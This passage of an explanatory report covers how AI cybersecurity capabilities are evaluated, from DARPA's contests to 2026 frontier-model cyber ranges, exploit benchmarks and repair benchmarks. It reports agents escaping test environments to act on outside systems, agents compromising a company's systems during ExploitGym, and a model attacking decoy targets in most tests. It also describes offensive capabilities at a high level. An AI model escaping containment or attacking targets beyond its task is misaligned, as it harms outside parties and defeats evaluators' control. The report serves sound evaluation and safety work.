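The comparison can't show that the basic tools would have beaten the competitors, because the tools had a much easier job. The fuzzer didn't have to divide its time among as many as 55 harnesses in one project. The agents didn't have to find the flaws they repaired, and none of the tools had to remove duplicates or run for six days. They also needed only one success in three attempts at each flaw, while each competitor had a single scored run.

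Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, so the results probably understate how many of the flaws current models could repair. They are most useful as a rough measure of how difficult each flaw is, but only for these techniques, because a flaw that a fuzzer misses may be easy for a model that reads the code.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques in contest conditions would have finished in the top three. Nobody built one, so this is an estimate, but the scoring formula makes it plausible. Finding 34 flaws immediately would earn 68 points, and each correct repair, submitted immediately and bundled with its PoV, would add 10. If it made no inaccurate submissions, the system would need to repair 15 of the 34 flaws to pass Theori's 210.7 points, or 22 if it submitted everything halfway to the deadline.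 The agents repaired about half of all the flaws, so 15 repairs looks achievable but 22 looks doubtful.

The researchers suggest that organisers of future contests enter simple systems of their own. These would face the same deadlines and awkward builds as the teams' systems, and their scores would replace this kind of estimate with a measurement. In an evaluation of a frontier model, an older model run in the same set-up could provide a similar reference point.

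### Mayhem against human teams

Comparing a machine's score with human scores shows how well it performs relative to people, which a ranking of machines alone can't show. Mayhem came last against 14 human teams at DEF CON, with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368 and the winners, PPP, had 113,555, according to the final scores from the tournament's organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016).

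Mayhem was within 2% of one of the best human teams in the world, but far behind the best. The organisers noted that it pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, adds that it was beating some of them on two of the three days. Brumley had a stake in both sides, since he ran the company that built Mayhem and was faculty mentor to PPP.

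Brumley also describes a line of code that PPP's players suspected was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit. Mayhem could exploit it because it could track a very complicated series of branches and the exact state of the program. In Brumley's view, people were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack.

The contest's conditions mostly favored the machine. Legitimate Business Syndicate had replaced the tournament's usual mix of challenges with programs for DECREE, CGC's simplified operating system, and gave every team the interface that CGC's machines had used. The human teams therefore had to work in an environment that Mayhem's builders had spent years preparing for. Mayhem's last place under those conditions is fairly strong evidence that, on ordinary software, the best machine of 2016 was far weaker than leading experts.

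The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Mayhem had 63% of the winners' points, but this doesn't mean it had 63% of their ability, because a team could score in the CGC format without doing anything. The organisers also had to recalculate the scores after the event because their software hadn't rerun successful PoVs in later rounds, although they had told some teams it would. Evaluators would get a clearer human comparison by giving people and models the same tasks, tools and time, and comparing which tasks each completed.

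### Repeatable scores and missing explanations

The CGC organisers could reproduce the random numbers in a round exactly, but elapsed time was much harder to repeat. They used it to measure how much a network filter slowed a service down. They tried counting the filter machine's processor cycles instead, but under Linux those counts varied a great deal too, so they moved all the infrastructure to FreeBSD and carefully adjusted its settings until the timings were repeatable. When they couldn't make a measurement stable enough, they changed the scoring formula to limit its effect. Price and colleagues advise other organisers to avoid elapsed time as a metric.

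AIxCC factored elapsed time into the score differently, by reducing the value of every proof of vulnerability and patch as the deadline approached. Two systems with equally good approaches could get different scores because one waited longer for a build to finish or a model provider to respond.

Fixing the random numbers makes the referee repeatable, but a language model can still give different answers to the same question. Team Atlanta took advantage of this variation by having several agents work on patches and using whatever passed its checks. Each system had only one scored run in the final, so nobody can tell how much the scores would have changed in a second. The 8.7-point gap between second and third place may well be smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

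When a system failed, the records often didn't show why. DARPA required systems to report their use of language models in a standard format but only encouraged teams to forward their other logs, and the records had gaps. Work was also spread across many machines, and teams didn't have to keep events in a logical order. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the full competition database, could establish when Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems went silent, but they don't give a cause. Their only explanation for Theori's poor results on Wireshark is that its system "may have had issues".

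Trail of Bits knew even less at first. It published its account of the final before DARPA had released all the data, attributed its second-place finish to accuracy, and didn't mention that its system had stopped.

The organisers had designed the records for watching the contest and calculating scores. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future organisers plan from the start to study failures, by saving intermediate results, each system's decisions, and snapshots of the machines it ran on. This detail is even more important in a capability evaluation, because without it an evaluator can't tell whether a blank result means the model tried and failed or never got the chance to try.

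### Instructions and hidden delays

The information in a prompt can also change a score a good deal. Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 twice on their 112 past bugs. In one run, the prompt included the scripts that the evaluators themselves used to build each project and run its existing tests. In the other, the agent had to work out how to do this from the project's files. The table shows how often its patches stopped the PoV:

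| Language | Bugs | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 25 | 72.0% | 92.0% |
| Go | 62 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| Rust | 25 | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| All | 112 | 74.1% | 77.7% |

Differences in build systems could explain the rise of 20 percentage points for C and C++. Go and Rust projects usually build with one standard command, while C and C++ projects use many different build systems, and an agent can't test its patch if it can't build the project. But the rise amounts to only five more bugs, and the researchers ran each version once. They attributed a two-bug drop in the Go result to chance. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although its direction makes sense.

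The instructions improved the quality of the patches less, raising the share that passed the developers' own tests only from 41.1% to 43.8% across all three languages. Supplying the instructions seems right for a test of how well a model can repair code, because a maintainer already knows how to build the project and an attacker can look it up. AIxCC did so by giving every system a standard way to build each challenge. An evaluator who also wants to know whether a model can handle an unfamiliar build should test that separately.

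Time limits can cause failures that look just like a lack of ability. While using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Le and colleagues noticed that some runs took tens of minutes longer than the agent's commands could account for. Claude Code was sending each command to a second, smaller model for a safety check before running it. The researchers' network set-up had no route to that model, so each request took about two minutes to time out before Claude Code ran the command anyway, which would add an hour to a run of thirty commands.

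These requests appeared in neither the agent's transcript nor the evaluation's own logs. The researchers found them only by checking the record of all model traffic, and fixed the problem by changing one setting. The delay had affected large projects most, because an agent needs many commands to find its way around them. Anyone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the model was bad at large projects. Le and colleagues recommend discarding such runs instead of counting them as failures.

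### Keeping the agent inside the test

AIxCC's network limits mainly kept the contest fair, and DARPA backed them by threatening to disqualify any team that attacked the infrastructure. Such a threat can deter engineers who want a prize, but an evaluator testing an agent has to rely on technical barriers. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and acted on outside computer systems. Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

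The physical gap around CGC's machines would have prevented this, but few evaluators of commercial models can copy it, because the agent needs a connection to the model, which normally runs on its developer's servers. AIxCC's short list of permitted connections is closer to what they can use. Each permitted connection is still a possible way out, including those to the sites from which some projects download software during a build. Evaluators can block those sites if they download everything a project needs before the test begins.

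## How 2026 evaluations of frontier models compare

By 2026, government testers had let leading AI models attack simulated company networks, developers had them write exploits for well-protected software, and researchers had published benchmarks for finding and repairing flaws. DARPA's contests rewarded attack and defence together, but most of the newer tests measure only one, and those that influence release decisions measure attack.

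### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an agent has to attack by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built one called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

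Each run had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The models were still making progress when they ran out of tokens, so a larger budget would probably have raised the scores.

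A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The earlier version finished in 3 of 10, and with so few runs the difference could easily be chance. The later version also completed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which is based on industrial control systems. This is better evidence of improvement, because the earlier version had not completed that range.

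The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders of The Last Ones had planted a weak route for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted route.

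Three OpenAI models attempted it:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The widely reported figures of five hours and $50 are from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. The institute observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

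Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limits on the result. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it, and it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were off, which is right for measuring what a model can do but means the result doesn't describe the public product.

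The builders also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than they had intended. The models still had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The 12 wins are therefore strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over this kind of network from the inside, but weak evidence that it could have got in from the internet. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

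### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Critical is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two ways for a model to reach that level in cybersecurity. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

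OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model to do so. Before reaching that conclusion, the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections.

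Neither condition includes a benchmark score, so experts have to judge what counts as "hardened" and how many systems are "many". OpenAI used benchmarks as supporting evidence and relied heavily on tests led by security experts. In one test, Astra built a complete browser attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. In another, it combined several operating system flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

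The security company Irregular, which tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, was more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Each challenge has a concrete objective that a referee can check, but no planted flaw and no known solution. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
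|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular concluded that Astra could threaten real systems but not fully hardened targets. For instance, Astra broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine while the browser's sandbox was off. A real attacker would have needed another exploit to escape the sandbox.

If Astra escaped one hardened browser's sandbox in OpenAI's tests, Irregular's unsolved challenges can't show that it lacks the ability, even though the two results seem to conflict. However, OpenAI doesn't name the browser or the operating system, so outsiders can't judge how well protected they were. The difficulty labels are also hard to rely on, since both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones.

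Zero Energy later gave OpenAI's rating some independent support. According to Thesis9, the institute considers its results evidence that the models meet the second condition, carrying out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The accidental head start weakens that claim a little, because breaking in is normally part of such an attack.

OpenAI also tests whether a model stays within its task. Agents working on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 exploitation tasks, had earlier compromised another company's systems, so OpenAI placed decoy targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the decoys instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. DARPA's organisers worried that engineers would cheat, but a very hard or impossible task can now lead the agent itself to cheat.

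Anthropic has run a more traditional exploitation test, using flaws that its own model had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and gained control of the processor's registers 29 more times. Register control is close to what CGC's final accepted as proof.

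### Benchmarks that include repair

CWE-bench, published in November 2026, is one of the broadest tests of defence. It has 250 tasks in eight programming languages, covering 185 types of weakness. Each task uses a real open-source project with new flaws injected. The agent receives the project and a description of the threats the project faces, and must find and repair the flaws within an hour. The agent isn't told what kind of flaw to look for, where to look or how many places need repair.

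Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues grade each attempt with the formula

R = S × F

where S is 1 if the patch blocks the exploits and F is 1 if the project's functional tests still pass. Otherwise each is 0, so an agent gets credit only for a repair that passes both checks. The researchers used panels of AI judges and manual review to find weaknesses in the checks before fixing them, but no AI judge affects the final score.

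They ran 11 agents four times on every task. The table shows four of them:

| Model | Average success per attempt | Solved in at least one of four attempts | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

The top score was 75.0% on C and C++ tasks but only 58.6% on Python tasks. Authentication was among the hardest areas. An evaluation limited to the memory errors that dominated DARPA's contests might therefore overstate a model's value to defenders, although the Python tasks may simply be harder.

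The scores have two drawbacks as measures of ability. They treat an agent that misses a flaw the same as one that finds it but repairs it badly, whereas AIxCC awarded separate points for discovery and repair. They also count a task as failed if a model's safety filter refuses it. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 tasks in all four attempts, more than any other agent, but never solved 68 others. Refusals could explain this pattern, but the model could also just be consistent.

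The researchers published 100 tasks and kept 150 private to guard against memorisation. The agents' scores on the two sets differ by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and the leading agents do not consistently score higher on either set. This is expected when the public tasks are new. If later models score much higher on the public set than on the private one, that will suggest they have learned the answers.

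CyberGym-E2E also gives agents no information about the flaw at the start. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues list it as a set of 920 tasks built from public OSS-Fuzz bugs in C and C++. The fixes are already public, so the risk that a model recalls them from training is greater than with newly injected flaws. Like AIxCC, CyberGym-E2E depends on projects that OSS-Fuzz can already build and test, which makes it closer to AIxCC than CWE-bench is.

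### AIxCC's flaws as test material

Researchers have also begun to use the AIxCC challenges to compare ways of building an agent. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 Java flaws from the final's delta scans, drawn from six projects including Log4j, PDFBox and Apache POI. The researchers are at Texas A&M University, which built one of the finalist systems.

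The researchers compared four designs. In a fixed workflow, the software always follows the same steps: it finds suspicious functions, asks a model for a patch, tests the patch and returns any errors to the model. A single agent chooses its own next step from a set of tools. A multi-agent system divides the work among specialised agents. The researchers rebuilt these three designs in a common framework and used Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, as the fourth.

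Every system received the source code, a working PoV, the harness, the functional tests and the code change that introduced the flaw. A patch passed if it stopped the PoV and the project still passed its tests. Claude Code repaired 16 of the 19 flaws and the best specialised design, a multi-agent system using GPT-5, repaired 13, but Claude Code used far more tokens. Some specialised systems repaired flaws that Claude Code could not. Dividing the work among several agents didn't consistently beat using one well-designed agent.

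Xu and colleagues conclude that a system's design and the number of attempts it makes matter more than the model alone. The comparison of 16 flaws with 13 can't establish that, because the gap is small and the systems used different models: Claude Code uses Anthropic's, and the best rival used OpenAI's. The pass rule is also weak, because a patch can satisfy it without removing the cause of the flaw. Human reviewers in a study by Zhang and colleagues rejected 38% of Claude Code's passing repairs of AIxCC flaws.

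The result still suggests that a scaffold built specially for patching may not show the most a model can do. A general coding agent did better on these tasks, as one also did on PatchBench.

### Opponents, networks and thresholds

The table compares DARPA's finals with three of the 2026 tests.

| Test | Tests defence | Active opponent | Whole network | Used to support a risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
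| CGC final | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AIxCC final | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zero Energy | No | No, only automated controls | Yes | Yes |
| ExploitBench | No | No | No | Yes, by OpenAI |
| CWE-bench | Yes | No | No | No |

The biggest advance over DARPA's designs is in scale. A CGC or AIxCC system dealt with one program at a time, so even a perfect score couldn't show whether the system could move from one computer to the next. Zero Energy tests that ability and whether a system can recover when a plan fails.

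The newer tests lack CGC's active opponents, who could observe an attack and respond. In The Last Ones, an agent could set off any number of security alerts without a penalty, so the AI Security Institute said in April that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The Institute announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had stronger defences, but it also had no one responding to attacks.

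This gap matters because models may have improved least at avoiding detection. Irregular also gave both OpenAI models a set of 22 short tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in network attacks and vulnerability research, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required evading defences, the two models scored 52% and 51%. The set is small, but these results are a reason not to assume that a model that succeeds on an unmonitored range would also succeed on a monitored one.

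Evaluators need to interpret a failure more carefully when the result supports a risk rating than when it decides a prize. According to Thesis9, the institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### What a passed test still shows

The difficult tests of 2026 were saturated within months. ExploitBench dates from May and was saturated by September. Models beat Zero Energy the first time it was used, although the institute had expected it to last. According to *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026), OpenAI reported in June that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which asks agents to reproduce known flaws, while the standard GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Ding and Wu found that the description and the repair pointed to the wrong defect in about 7% of CyberGym tasks, a larger share than the 3.8-percentage-point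 gap between the two models.

A saturated test still sets a lower limit on what a model can do. Thesis9 reports that the institute describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". For a risk threshold, a lower limit may be all an evaluator needs. If the threshold is the ability to take over a defended network, a model that does so has crossed it, however much more it could do.

Repeated passes also give some information about reliability. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have a 5% chance of winning 12 runs out of 12 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on Zero Energy is therefore very probably above 78%, but 12 runs are too few to distinguish 85% from 99%.

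Time and cost can separate models that all pass. For a typical win, GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 40% of the money and 36% of the time that GPT-6 Astra did, which matters to an attacker with many targets. Saturated tests are also still worth running on cheaper models, because they show when an ability that once needed the best model becomes widely affordable. On CWE-bench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came within ten percentage points of the leader at about a fiftieth of the cost.

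Developers can also replace the tasks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have learned about ExploitBench's flaws in training, so it built a private version from 20 serious flaws, made public between June and August 2026, in the same JavaScript engine, V8. noze.it's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the private version, compared with 100% on the original.

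The missing 61 points may reflect memorisation, or the new flaws may be harder. Separating the two explanations would require testing a model that had seen neither set. The newer version restores room to measure progress, at least until models pass it too. On that version, Astra also used two zero-days in V8 that the evaluators hadn't known about, which shows that a fixed list of flaws can't cover everything a model might exploit.

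ExploitGym leaves more room for higher scores. Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze.it. If that score covers all 898 tasks, Astra solved about 380, compared with 239 that all the models tested in May had solved between them.

### Tests on live software

Real software contains flaws that nobody has found, which makes it a source of harder tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased cyber model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that a single run, which cost $1.2 million, produced patches for 948 validated flaws. All were local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone who can already run programs on a machine take full control of it.

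Groups of agents that OpenAI called scouts and analysts searched the code. Later stages validated each flaw, assessed whether an attacker could exploit it and wrote a patch. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents built a working exploit for each of the 948 flaws, at about $1,280 per flaw. A working exploit is much stronger proof than AIxCC required, since an AIxCC system only had to crash a program.

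The run is a more persuasive demonstration than any benchmark score, because the flaws were real and the Linux kernel is among the most closely examined software in the world. But the most important number for measuring the model's performance is missing, which is how many such flaws the kernel contained. AIxCC planted 63 flaws, so it could calculate that its systems found 86% of them (54). OpenAI's model found nearly 95% of the kernel's flaws if there were 1,000, but under 10% if there were 10,000. A second run might hint at the total, because finding mostly new flaws would mean that many had remained. Finding the same ones again would be harder to interpret, since the model could be missing the same flaws each time.

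It is also unclear how many of the flaws were new. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that a third were being publicly discussed. Such a flaw is still dangerous if unrepaired, but finding it is weaker evidence of original discovery.

The cost per flaw depends heavily on the target. The seven AIxCC finalists together spent about $356,000, or $6,600 for each planted flaw that at least one of them found. OpenAI spent $1,280 per flaw, about a fifth as much, on harder work that included exploits. The AIxCC figure is higher partly because it covers cloud computing as well as models, and because the teams repeatedly found the same flaws. The cost per flaw is also lower in code where flaws are common, because a system has to search less to find each one.

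The model's patches are also hard to evaluate. Nobody has reference repairs for 948 newly found flaws, so kernel maintainers have to review the patches. Their verdicts would be excellent evidence of quality, but reviewing takes a lot of their time and the results arrive long after the run.

Evaluators can still use live software to tell which of two models is better if both search the same version with the same budget, and OpenAI reports that stronger models found more vulnerabilities. But once maintainers repair the flaws, a later model faces a different and probably harder target.

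FrontierCyber avoids part of the problem by counting objectives instead of flaws. An evaluator can't know how many flaws a database system contains, but can ask the agent to run code on the server and check whether it succeeds. The number of objectives is fixed, so Irregular can report 86 out of 226 as a proper success rate. Irregular compared the two OpenAI models on the same snapshot of the benchmark to keep the comparison fair. The highest possible score is still unknown, because some of the systems may have no flaw that would allow the attack.

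### Whether to measure attack or defence first

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues want evaluators to pay more attention to defence. They point out that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to repair every flaw without breaking the software. Their example is a file server that builds file names from user input. One careless function is enough for an attacker to read private files, but the defender has to correct all such functions and keep downloads working. Testing whether a model can write an exploit for the server therefore doesn't measure whether it can make the server safe.

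Tests of attack have multiplied faster than tests of defence because evaluators have tended to measure what is easy to check. Running an exploit shows whether it works, but a patch that stops one exploit may leave others open. The shortage of good defensive tests is therefore no guide to how important defence is.

According to Mascellino, OpenAI argued in June 2026 that AI had made fixing flaws harder than finding them. If so, evaluations most need to measure whether models can write good patches and avoid sending maintainers useless ones. OpenAI was promoting its own patching tools at the time, but the Linux run supports its claim, since few projects could easily handle 948 security fixes at once.

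The argument for measuring attack first is that overlooking a model's skill at attack could do more harm than overlooking its skill at repair. A developer may release the model without adequate safeguards and be unable to undo the damage, whereas overlooking its skill at repair leaves some software unrepaired for longer. OpenAI's Critical threshold reflects this priority, since both of its conditions concern attack.

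Attacking ability may also translate more directly into real effects than defensive ability. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can use a new exploit at once, but defenders must review, release and install a patch before it helps. A high score on CWE-bench could therefore overstate how much a model would help defenders in the near term. The evidence so far is mixed. Martin notes that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, while nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

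The balance can also change abruptly from one model to the next. Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. It had to revise that assessment a month later, when Mythos Preview produced 181 working Firefox exploits. A developer that tested only defence would have missed the change.

The case for testing attack first is stronger when a developer is deciding whether to release a model at all than when it is deciding who should get access. OpenAI restricts Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to approved security users. That policy makes sense only if those users gain enough to justify the risk, and tests of attack can't measure how much they gain.
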